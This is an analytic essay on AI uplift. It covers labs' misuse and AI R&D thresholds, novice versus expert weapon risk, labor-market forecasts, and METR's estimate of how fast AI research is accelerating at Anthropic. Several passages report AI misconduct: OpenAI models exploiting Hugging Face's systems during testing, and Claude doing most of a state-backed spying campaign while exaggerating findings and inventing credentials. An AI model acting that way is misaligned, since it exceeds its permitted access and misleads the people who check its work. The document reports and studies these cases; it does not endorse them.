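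The framework commits OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In practice, OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in one stage of training for its latest models, and says that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in mid-August. Part of the reason was a separate security incident.

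### Novices or experts

People disagree about whether companies should worry more about novices or experts. The case for novices is that there are far more of them. Suppose one person in a million would try to kill a great many people if they could. A country of 300 million would then have 300 would-be attackers. If 200,000 of its people have biology PhDs, the expected number of would-be attackers among them is 0.2. If AI raised these experts' chance of success from 0 to 100%, it would add only 0.2 expected successful attacks. Raising the novices' chance by about 0.07 percentage points would add the same number.

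The argument is weak where it assumes that experts and novices are equally likely to attempt an attack. People with graduate degrees worked in the weapons programs of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The FBI concluded that a US Army biodefense scientist had mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Two cases can't establish a rate, but there have been few serious attempts of any kind, and trained people were prominent in them. A group can also recruit the expertise it lacks, so experts may be more common among its members than in the general population.

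Another argument for focusing on experts is that they should be able to use a new model's abilities before novices can, because they know which questions to ask and can spot bad answers. On this view, a company that waits for novices to succeed in a trial gets its warning late, because the same model, or an earlier one, may already have helped people who were missing only one or two pieces of knowledge.

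Uplift is the difference AI makes, so people with exactly the right training, who could already make a weapon, gain little from being told how. But there are few such people. A biologist from a neighboring field may know enough to use good advice and still be unable to do the work alone. This could be the group to watch, and a threshold defined by "basic" training on one side and "expert" on the other doesn't clearly cover it.

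Expert uplift is hard to measure because a new PhD isn't comparable to a virologist with 20 years of experience. Giving each expert one task with AI and another without, as in the Java trial, would help, but the tasks would have to be equally hard. Researchers would also have to be willing to run a study that makes experts better at something dangerous.

The safeguards a company needs also depend on the attacker, because filters that stop most novices may only inconvenience a team that has months to defeat them. If a model could help people with basic training, Anthropic recommends that developers reliably block dangerous uses and guard against opportunistic theft of the model. If it could help well-funded teams, Anthropic recommends protections that even skilled, well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to get around.

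### Counting expected successes

A small calculation shows why a high number of novices doesn't settle the matter. All the figures are invented.

| | Attempts | Success without AI | Success with AI | Expected successes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.14% | 0.4 |
| Expert teams | 10 | 10% | 20% | 1 |

Although there are a hundred times as many novices as experts, AI adds 2.5 times as many successful attacks through the experts. If each expert attack did ten times as much harm as a novice's, AI would add 25 times as much expected harm through the experts. AI would add more successful attacks through novices if more than 2,500 of them tried.

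AI may also change how many people try. If easier access to help led another 1,000 novices to try, the total number of expected successes would rise from 1 to 2.8, an increase of 1.8 instead of 0.4. A trial can't detect this effect, because the researchers decide how many people take part.

A trial also could not detect the novices' improvement. Each group would need about 157,000 people to have a 90% chance of detecting an increase from 0.1% to 0.14% at the usual significance level. Detecting an increase from 10% to 20% among expert teams would take about 260 teams in each group, still far more than anyone is likely to recruit. Companies therefore have to estimate such small probabilities from easier tasks and separate steps, and the estimates will be rough.

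### When speed alone adds danger

Someone working on a weapon in secret has a reason to hurry. If the authorities have a 5% chance of discovering the project each month, then

chance of finishing undetected = 0.95^(months needed)

A 24-month project has a 29% chance of success. If AI cuts the time to 12 months, the chance rises to 54%, even though the team could have done all of the work without AI.

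On a completion curve, this risk turns speedup into something that looks like capability extension. Suppose that detection ends projects at a constant rate λ, and that completion times follow the simple formula from the first section. The share of projects that ever finish is then

c ÷ (1 + λτ)

instead of c. A 5% monthly risk corresponds to a λ of 0.051. If every team would finish eventually, halving τ from 24 months to 12 raises the share that finish from 45% to 62%. (These figures are higher than 29% and 54% because here some projects finish early, while in the first example they all take the same time.)

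Haste can cancel the advantage, because a team that buys the same supplies in half the time may attract more attention. If the monthly risk of detection doubles to 10%, a 12-month project has only a 28% chance of going undetected. The team could also be noticed by using an AI service that monitors its customers.

OpenAI has no formal threshold for nuclear weapons, but it studies whether a model could "enable or significantly accelerate" the development of a nuclear threat while the people behind it remain undetected. Its biological thresholds don't mention speed or secrecy. Read literally, neither would apply if the ten expert teams in the example doubled their success with a known weapon or halved the time it takes, because the teams are not novices and would not be producing anything new. The gap matters less in practice, since a model that helps experts this much would probably also reach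 the novice threshold, and the resulting safeguards cover every user. DeepMind's expected-harm standard would include such teams if their resources were modest enough.

### Who gained what in two cyberattacks

In an August 2025 threat report, Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude to develop ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. He sold it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic concluded that he couldn't have written or repaired the more complicated parts without AI.

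In the second case, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group had used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organizations and had got into a small number of them. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to Anthropic, AI did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

The ransomware seller appears to have gained a new ability, while the espionage group mostly gained speed and scale. A state-backed group could presumably have broken into networks before, using more staff. If "80–90% of the work" means staff hours, the same people could run five to ten times as many operations. That estimate is probably too high, because Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented login details, and someone had to check its output.

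Neither case had a control group, so what the attackers would have done without AI is a guess. AI let the ransomware seller do something he couldn't have done alone, but if he would otherwise have bought a finished product or hired a programmer, it mainly saved him money. His customers may have gained very little, because criminals had been renting and selling ransomware to one another for years and they could have bought it from someone else. The espionage group's alternative was more staff, which a state can usually find, but skilled staff are limited, and AI could let the group go after targets that had never been worth their time.

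OpenAI's High cyber threshold fits the espionage better because it concerns removing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, not who can now write malware. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, although both attackers used the company's model. Anthropic dealt with them by other means, such as banning their accounts.

Astra's attack on the browser makes it harder to distinguish between novices and experts. OpenAI's staff gave it little more than a goal and some standard tools, so someone with unrestricted access and no training might get a working attack that would otherwise have required a specialist. A specialist could save weeks and try several targets at once. The model's developer would have to guard against both extending the novice's abilities and speeding up the specialist's work.

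In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models other than Astra also exploited the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. OpenAI responded by isolating its research systems more strictly and monitoring its models more closely during training and testing. Uplift doesn't apply to this kind of harm, because there was no human user whose ability could be compared with and without AI.

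## Labor forecasts: time saved and who can enter an occupation

AI companies' misuse thresholds depend on who AI enables to do something dangerous, but forecasts of AI's effect on the economy mostly leave out who it enables to do ordinary jobs. Economists estimate how much time AI saves people who already do each kind of work, add up the savings, and convert the total into extra output.

Many of these forecasts start from O*NET, a US government database that describes about a thousand occupations and lists the tasks in each. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) had people and GPT-4 rate the database's 19,265 tasks for exposure to language models. They counted a task as exposed if a model, or software built on one, would at least halve the time a person needs for it without lowering quality.

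On these ratings, a model alone could significantly speed up about 15% of US workers' tasks, and software built on models would raise the share to between 47% and 56%. About 19% of workers had at least half of their tasks exposed, and exposure tended to be higher in better-paid jobs. By the human raters' judgments, only 3% of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to the language models of the time. That share rose to as much as 49% after allowing for other kinds of generative AI and for additional software that companies had yet to build.

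Exposure measures possible speedup. As Eloundou and colleagues point out, it doesn't distinguish between AI that helps a worker and AI that replaces one. It also leaves out capability extension, because AI can halve the time a person takes on a task only if they could already do it.

### From hours saved to output

To get from tasks to the whole economy, forecasters often use Hulten's theorem, a result from growth accounting. In a simple form,

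rise in output ≈ Σ (task's share of total cost) × ln(time without AI ÷ time with AI)

where ln is the natural logarithm and Σ sums over all tasks. Suppose a task accounts for 10% of all paid work and becomes 1% faster. Output rises by about 0.1%, because that is how much labor the improvement frees.

The theorem is reliable only for small changes. When AI makes a task five times faster, the gain also depends on how much more of the task people do. Cunningham and Whitfill explain that using the logarithm means assuming people do 1% more of a task when its time falls by 1%. They then spend the same share of the week on the task and get more done.

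Tamkin and McCrory (2025) used this method for Anthropic. They had Claude read 100,000 of its conversations with users and estimate how long each task took with AI and how long a professional would have needed without it. The average estimated saving was 80%. Claude also estimated how workers in each occupation divide their time. They assumed no gain on tasks that didn't appear in the conversations.

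By METR's account, people regularly used Claude for about 11% of tasks, weighted by wages. The calculation is then

0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.177

which METR gives as about 17%. (Converting back from logarithms makes it 19%.) Tamkin and McCrory assumed that everyone would adopt AI within ten years, so they spread the gain over a decade. This gives 1.8% a year, enough to roughly double recent US productivity growth.

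Small changes in the method can greatly change the estimated gain. In an earlier note, Cunningham (2025) assumed that the share of tasks was about 25%, which would make the gain 0.25 × ln 5, or 40%. With a share of 11% and no change in people's mix of tasks, the work they did in a week before AI would take 91% as long, and output could rise by only 10%. Measuring the gain by how long the new mix of tasks would take without AI would give 44%. The 10% and 44% figures are METR's uplift on old tasks and uplift on new tasks, applied to the whole economy.

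The 80% figure is also rough. On 1,000 software tasks with recorded times, Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for developers' own estimates, which is respectable given that Claude had only each task's title and description. A bigger problem is that the estimate omits any time the user spends checking and fixing the answer after leaving the chat, because the transcript ends there. Anthropic acknowledges that this probably makes the estimated savings too large.

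METR has a different objection, which is that the 11% describes work people did before AI, while the fivefold speedup comes from the requests they make now. Each O*NET task covers a broad group of activities, such as preparing memos and reports, and people tend to shift towards the activities in that group that AI speeds up most.

Suppose a manager used to write plain memos, which take an hour with or without AI. A memo with charts and background research would have taken five hours and been worth only 5% more, so she never wrote one. AI cuts the five hours to one, so she switches. Her transcripts show a fivefold speedup, but she spends as long on memos as before and their value has risen by only 5%. If all of the 11% were like this, the gain for the economy would be 0.11 × ln 1.05, or about half a percent. The true bias depends on how far people have switched within each group, which is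 hard to learn from transcripts alone.

### Why Acemoglu's forecast is so much lower

The economist Daron Acemoglu used the same theorem and reached a far smaller number. His paper *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025, first circulated in 2024) forecast that AI would raise total factor productivity (output relative to labor and capital combined) by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Multiplying the first three rows of the table gives each forecast.

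| | Anthropic | Acemoglu |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work affected | 11% | 4.6% |
| Saving on that work | 1.61 (ln 5) | 0.27 |
| Labor's share of costs | 0.64 | 0.535 |
| Rise in total factor productivity over ten years | about 11% | 0.66% |

The forecasts differ by a factor of about 17, of which the saving per task accounts for a factor of six. Acemoglu based his 27% on the experiments by Noy and Zhang and by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Those experiments used models too old for his figure to describe current AI. Anthropic's 80% is probably too high for a task that includes checking the result.

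Acemoglu also expected much less adoption. He started from Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, which classified about 20% of work as exposed, and assumed that companies would find it profitable to automate 23% of that within ten years. The 23% came from research on computer vision, so it may be a poor guide to language models, which need less custom equipment. Tamkin and McCrory assumed that everyone would use AI for every task in their data, but also that AI would never improve on the models of 2025.

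### Which tasks disappear

Both forecasts treat an hour saved the same way, whatever the task. But *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) argues that wages depend heavily on which tasks machines take over.

In the model, each worker can do every task up to a certain level of difficulty and none above it. Each occupation combines tasks of several levels, and everyone in it has to do all the tasks that machines don't, so the hardest remaining task determines who can enter.

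If machines take over an occupation's simpler tasks, workers spend more of the day on the difficult ones and each produces more. Wages rise, but employment falls relative to other occupations because people who could do only the simpler tasks no longer qualify. If machines take over the expert tasks instead, more people qualify and enter, so employment rises and wages fall. For these newcomers, the machine is a capability extension because it does the part of the job they couldn't do.

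In the model, an occupation can go through both phases. Its wage rises as automation moves from less expert tasks to more expert ones, then drops abruptly once machines can do its last expert task. A forecaster who extrapolated from the years of rising pay would miss the drop.

Autor and Thompson's main example is accounting clerks and inventory clerks in the United States. Computers took over routine work in both jobs. Accounting clerks mostly lost their simpler tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept the problems that needed training to solve. Inventory clerks lost their more skilled tasks and were left with counting, stocking and weighing.

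| | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Real hourly wage, 1980 | Real hourly wage, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

To test the idea more widely, Autor and Thompson compared government task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations. They used a language model's numerical representations of meaning to identify which tasks had disappeared and which were new. They measured expertise by vocabulary, because a task description that needs rare words used mostly in one field, such as "elasticity", probably describes specialized work.

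They estimate that when one occupation's expertise requirement rises by a tenth of a standard deviation more per decade than another's, its wages grow about 1.8% more per decade and its employment about 5% less. The 95% confidence intervals run from roughly 0.8% to 2.7% for wages and from 1% to 9% for employment. The number of tasks has a separate effect that moves wages and employment in the same direction. Occupations with 10% more tasks had about 3% higher wages and 14% higher employment.

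The results are strong enough to take the theory seriously but not to make precise forecasts with it. Changes in expertise account for only about 4% of the differences in wage growth that other factors leave unexplained. The employment effect comes mainly from tasks that disappeared; for new tasks the estimate is indistinguishable from zero. The vocabulary measure works badly for managers, whose task descriptions are full of vague phrases like "improve efficiency". When an occupation's average wage falls, Autor and Thompson can't confidently separate the effect of lower pay for existing workers from that of less skilled workers arriving.

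Four occupations, including telephone operators, contradicted the model because their employment collapsed. The model assumes that every job keeps some simple tasks that machines can't do, so newcomers always have something to do. That assumption is much less safe with AI than it was with the computers of 1980 to 2018.

### The newcomers' side

*The Turing Transformation* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023) focuses on who can enter an occupation. It argues that using AI to copy one worker's rare skill may be what lets many others do something new. The paper was a response to economists who want researchers to build AI that helps people do new things instead of AI that copies what people already do.

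In the model, a job has two tasks, one that only specialists do well and one that anyone can do. Before AI, firms hire only specialists, who do both. AI then takes over the specialist task at some cost, and some output is lost because the same person no longer does both tasks.

In an invented example, there are three other workers for every specialist. A specialist produces 1 unit a day and earns at most that, while the others each earn 0.5 units a day outside the industry. With AI, each worker produces 0.84 units a day after costs. If workers receive all of that, a specialist who earned the full unit loses 16%, and each of the others gains 68%. For every specialist, total pay in the industry rises from 1 to 3.36 units a day. Agrawal and colleagues call this outcome a Turing Transformation. If there were no other workers, AI would only lower the specialists' pay. Agrawal and colleagues also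 caution that the AI's owners may have enough market power to keep the gains.

The best-known example from Agrawal and colleagues is London's taxi drivers, who have to pass a test of the city's streets called the Knowledge. Most study for three or four years. Navigation software now gives anyone with a phone much of the same ability. In the United States, about 200,000 people worked as professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many drove for Uber alone. Agrawal and colleagues cite evidence that taxi drivers' earnings fell.

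Navigation software accounts for only part of the growth in the number of drivers. Uber also matched drivers with passengers, let people work a few hours a week, and often avoided cities' limits on taxi numbers. Many of its drivers work part-time, so headcounts overstate the growth in driving.

### One occupation, two wage forecasts

A hypothetical taxi trade shows how the two methods can disagree. Suppose drivers spend 10% of their time planning routes, and software halves that time. The task is exposed under Eloundou and colleagues' definition. Hulten's theorem gives 0.10 × ln 2, so output per driver rises by about 7%. (A figure of 5% would be more accurate because a trip needs only one route, but the difference hardly matters here.) If pay follows productivity, drivers should earn more.

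The expertise argument adds the number of drivers. Suppose a 1% cut in fares brings 2% more trips, and fares adjust until passengers take every trip on offer. Then

earnings per driver are proportional to √(trips per driver ÷ number of drivers)

If the number of drivers stays the same, a 7% rise in trips per driver increases each driver's earnings by about 3% rather than 7%, because fares fall slightly. If the software also makes years of study unnecessary and the number of drivers doubles, each driver's earnings fall by 27%.

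Other software could save drivers the same amount of time by handling bookings and payments, but they would still need to know the streets. A forecast based on time saved would be the same for both kinds of software.

| Software | Output per driver | Number of drivers | Fares | Earnings per driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookings and payments | +7% | Unchanged | −3% | +3% |
| Navigation | +7% | Doubled | −32% | −27% |

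Existing drivers are much worse off with the navigation software, but passengers save almost a third on fares, and the newcomers presumably drive because it pays better than their alternatives. A forecast that counted only the existing drivers' hours would show none of these effects.

AI can also produce skill compression among existing drivers without changing who can drive. *AI, Skill, and Productivity* examines a tool that suggests routes where taxi drivers are likely to find customers. Only low-skilled drivers benefited, which narrowed the productivity gap by 14%.

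Navigation is an unusually favorable case for newcomers, because a wrong turn is easy to notice and correct. In many professions, someone has to catch the AI's mistakes. If that takes an expert, checking becomes the hardest remaining task, and newcomers still can't enter the occupation. The BCG consultants who used ChatGPT for data science mostly still handed in wrong answers, so AI hadn't removed the need for a data scientist.

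Rules can also keep people out of an occupation. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that AI diagnosis could greatly expand what nurses do, and the United States has about 3 million registered nurses and 760,000 physicians and surgeons. But a nurse with an accurate diagnostic tool would still need legal permission to diagnose patients in place of a doctor. Forecasters therefore have to consider licensing and liability, as well as skill, when predicting who can enter an occupation.

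### Evidence from Denmark

Some of the best data on what has happened so far comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked large surveys of chatbot use to official records of earnings and hours. Workers saved 3% of their time on average. Chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any occupation, and the confidence intervals ruled out average effects larger than 1%, so pay did not rise by as much as the time saved.

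A later version of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* rules out effects on earnings or hours larger than 2% after two years. It also finds no effect for intensive users, workers who reported large benefits, or early-career jobs. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, March 2026 version) again finds no effect on earnings or hours, though most employers in exposed occupations have introduced chatbots and new AI-related tasks are widespread. These include generating content, overseeing AI and integrating it with other systems.

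The 3% is well below the 9% of working time that Anthropic's inputs imply (11% of tasks, each taking 80% less time). Part of the difference comes from Tamkin and McCrory's assumption of universal adoption, and part may come from the time people spend on AI's output outside the chat. The Danish results also largely predate current AI agents, so they are better evidence of how slowly wages respond than of how much time AI can save now.

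Comparisons of workers who use chatbots with workers who don't are a weaker test of the expertise argument, because they can't detect a fall in wages that affects both groups equally, which is what an influx of newcomers would cause. They also cover only two years, a short time for people to change occupations, while Autor and Thompson's data cover almost four decades.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* reports that Danish workers who adopted chatbots tended to move into higher-paying occupations where the tools are more relevant, though too few moved to affect average earnings. AI may have helped them qualify for these occupations, but they may also have been ambitious people who were more likely both to try a chatbot and to change jobs.

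### What workers did with the time

In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied how AI changes the working week by following 7,137 office workers at 66 companies between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of the workers, chosen at random, got Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant inside the email, document and meeting software they already used.

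Workers who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a 31% reduction. The average saving across everyone who received it, including people who rarely used it, was 1.3 hours a week, or about 3% of a 40-hour week, which is similar to the Danish figure. Regular users may also have finished documents 5–25% faster, but they spent as much time in meetings as before.

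Dillon and colleagues conclude that people changed what they could change alone but not what required coordination with colleagues. The typical participant had only one close coworker with Copilot, so teams had little reason to reorganize. The number of documents people wrote didn't rise significantly, which Dillon and colleagues interpret as a sign that workers hadn't taken on new responsibilities.

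That inference is weaker than the email result because the data record when people opened messages and edited files, but not what they wrote. A marketer who started producing financial analyses in the same number of documents would look unchanged. The experiment is good evidence of speedup but provides little evidence about capability extension. It also can't show whether the saved hours became extra output, as forecasts based on Hulten's theorem assume.

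### Junior hiring and new entrants

In their 2025 review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that US companies adopting AI reduced hiring of employees aged 22 to 25 by 13%, with graduates of middle-ranking universities hit hardest. This early evidence conflicts with the expectation that companies might hire more people with less training if AI lets such people do skilled work. The Danish studies found no comparable effect on early-career jobs.

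The US result can be consistent with the customer support study, where new agents gained the most from AI. A tool can make each junior worker more productive and still reduce the number a company needs. AI may also do the simple tasks that companies used to give to beginners. In Autor and Thompson's model, removing such tasks raises the expertise the job requires and keeps beginners out, even if AI would help those who got in.

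These explanations have different implications for pay. If AI has taken over the simple tasks, wages for the remaining staff should rise relative to other occupations, as they did for accounting clerks. If companies need fewer people because each one works faster, there is less reason to expect a rise. Hiring figures alone can't show which explanation is right, and companies that adopt AI may have been cutting junior jobs for other reasons.

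Employment figures can also miss people who gain an ability without changing occupation. Agrawal and colleagues cite a study in which machine translation raised eBay sellers' exports by 17.5%. The sellers could deal with customers whose language they didn't speak without becoming translators. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand on freelance platforms fell by 20–50% for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation. Statistics on translators would include that lost work but not the sellers' new ability.

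A better test would follow individual workers instead of occupations, recording their training, earlier jobs and current tasks. If AI is opening skilled work to outsiders, the share of workers in those jobs without the usual qualifications should rise, and it should rise most where AI has taken over the task that used to keep them out.

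## AI research at Anthropic: from faster researchers to faster progress

When AI speeds up the people who build AI, better models may arrive sooner and speed them up even more. Speeding up an accounting clerk doesn't improve the AI in this way. Anthropic and OpenAI both treat this feedback loop as a possible danger in their safety policies.

Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's effective output, as if the person did everything that much faster, including reading, thinking and sitting in meetings. AI R&D acceleration is the factor by which AI speeds up AI progress. Researcher uplift is usually larger, because progress also depends on computing power, which faster researchers don't automatically get more of.

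### Thresholds for speed and for ability

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 has a threshold for dramatic acceleration with two conditions, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. First, overall capabilities must be improving, or be expected to improve, at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Second, AI's automation of research must be a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

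OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for "AI self-improvement", and a model can reach the higher one in either of two ways.

| Threshold | What triggers it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Progress at twice its earlier pace, plausibly because of AI | Speed |
| OpenAI, High | Help worth as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Extra labor |
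| OpenAI, Critical (by ability) | An AI agent that outperforms human research scientists | What the model can do alone |
| OpenAI, Critical (by speed) | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running | Speed |

A company could meet either speed condition with AI that only helps people do what they already do. One practical advantage of using ability as a trigger is that a company can test a model for it before its researchers have used the model for long. Faster progress shows up only after it has continued for months, so OpenAI calls its speed condition a lagging indicator.

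OpenAI's High level is more like adding staff than making existing staff faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, argues that multiplying a company's staff is much less useful than multiplying everyone's speed by the same factor. High may therefore correspond to a researcher uplift below 2. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI has placed GPT-6.2 Astra at this level.

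### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, by Anthropic's count, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the company's programs as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used that figure in July to estimate researcher uplift. (He gives the estimate as his own opinion and notes that some colleagues disagree.) His simplest model is

researcher uplift = (growth in code)^β × (growth in other work)^(1 − β)

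where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If coding was half the job and AI did nothing for the other half, uplift is 8^0.5 × 1, or about 2.8.

The result depends heavily on β. The same formula gives 1.9 if coding was 30% of the job and 4.3 if it was 70%. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says he is quite unsure of it.

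The simple formula also assumes that the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 1. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. It is high if researchers can use extra code to try twenty ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to try, and low if extra code is useless without more thinking. Kwa tried other values and found that the result hardly changed.

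| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speedup per hour needed for 8× code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

When code is a poor substitute for other research work, researchers cut back on coding once they have enough code. They would then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would also free many hours for other work. When code is a good substitute, researchers spend most of the day coding, so a modest speedup is enough to explain the eightfold rise. The overall benefit is about the same in both cases because the larger speedup applies to less useful work.

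They come out so nearly equal because of a numerical accident. If M is the growth in code and σ the elasticity, then for σ near 1

change in ln(uplift) ≈ β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The bracket is zero when ln M is 2, which means M is about 7.4. At 8 it is only 0.08.

The argument assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly. Demirer and colleagues' estimate for ordinary software, an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, is a reason to wonder. Put into Kwa's model, 0.25 would require coding to be more than 250 times faster and to take up less than 2% of researchers' time. Kwa regards much milder figures than these as implausible and concludes that code and other work must substitute for each other reasonably well. A skeptic could keep the low elasticity and conclude that people at Anthropic are writing more code than is useful. (The two elasticities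 also describe somewhat different inputs, so they needn't match.)

### When lines of code mislead

AI may write more lines of code than a person would for the same function. In METR's first developer trial, the ten developers with suitable data added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines to a task when they could use AI. Adjusting by Kwa's rough central figure of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and researcher uplift to 2.1.

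Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. Code per contributor was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter, and 8 times in the quarter after. AI already wrote most of the code when that rise began, so a switch from terse humans to wordy models can't explain the rest of it. But he also notes that researchers with a lot of AI code may stop reading it, which can let it become bloated.

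Some of the extra code may be barely useful, like the Cadillac tasks described earlier. Kwa says people at METR have generated a visualizer for the dependencies between a project's tasks and redone a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. He reasons that such code must be worth something, because people choose to spend time on it. If AI makes it 25 times faster to write, code that would take an hour to write by hand must be worth at least a twenty-fifth of an hour of work on core code, which is a very low minimum.

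These problems compound. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and half of what remains after trimming is nearly worthless, the real increase is 2.7 times and researcher uplift is about 1.6.

AI also probably speeds up throwaway scripts more than code where a mistake would ruin a large experiment. Allowing for this, Kwa gets 2.3 to 2.7 without a correction for wordiness and 1.8 to 2.1 with it. His central estimate is about 2.5. That estimate excludes help with non-coding work. If AI made that work 30% faster, the simple formula would give 3.2 instead of 2.8.

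Other estimates for Anthropic from the same year differ widely. In a staff survey in March 2026, the median answer was a fourfold increase in output. Greenblatt guessed a factor of about 1.55 in his response to the survey. The survey question may explain part of the gap, since people's speedup on their current tasks tends to exceed the increase in the value of their work. Redwood Research complains that Anthropic published almost nothing about what it asked.

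### METR's estimate of faster progress

Code counts and surveys are indirect evidence, since the company's threshold concerns how fast its models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied that directly. METR worked on it from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, interviewing around fifteen Anthropic employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

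The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose after October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

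That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable choices, such as a different assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well. The figure is 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR says it may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

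Taking other evidence into account as well, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before. It wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could be read as showing an unchanged trend with one jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models. A single jump would be less worrying than a lasting change of pace, but it is harder to believe once the unreleased models are included. It's also possible that both happened. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. This is one reader's fit to a few points, but it shows that we can't tell from the graph how much of the gain will continue.

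The result also depends on the baseline. Anthropic had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which makes the later pace look better by comparison. The threshold in its policy is twice the *fastest* earlier sustained rate, while METR used the average over nineteen months as its baseline. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The public figures are consistent with both views.

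### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) isn't the explanation, but it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

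Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that 80% is too high because companies also use computing power to test ideas. When AI lets researchers test more ideas, Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them. Counting that separately, Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50%. A formula by Greenblatt, which gives labor a weight of 0.55 and experiment compute 0.45, shows the rough arithmetic. If both grew by the same factor, labor would account for 55% of the combined effect, and 55% of 80% is 44%.

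Whether this is a correction or a different way of counting depends on the question. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers faster, AI is still an indirect cause of what the computing power achieved. For a regulator deciding whether to limit research compute, as Tadepalli would like, the separate figure is more useful. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) makes the opposite factual assumption, that the growth of labor has accelerated and the growth of computing power hasn't. Anthropic could presumably resolve this disagreement with its own records.

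Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Bot Mutiny says the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

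Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment, and METR has been fairly open about what might influence it. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that companies give it access and free use of their models. METR also admits that it could later lose access if it criticizes redactions. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it splits its computing power between safety and capabilities.

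Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. A benchmark of such tasks can show that models improve faster at them, but not that models improve equally fast at deciding which experiment is worth running.

### The August risk report

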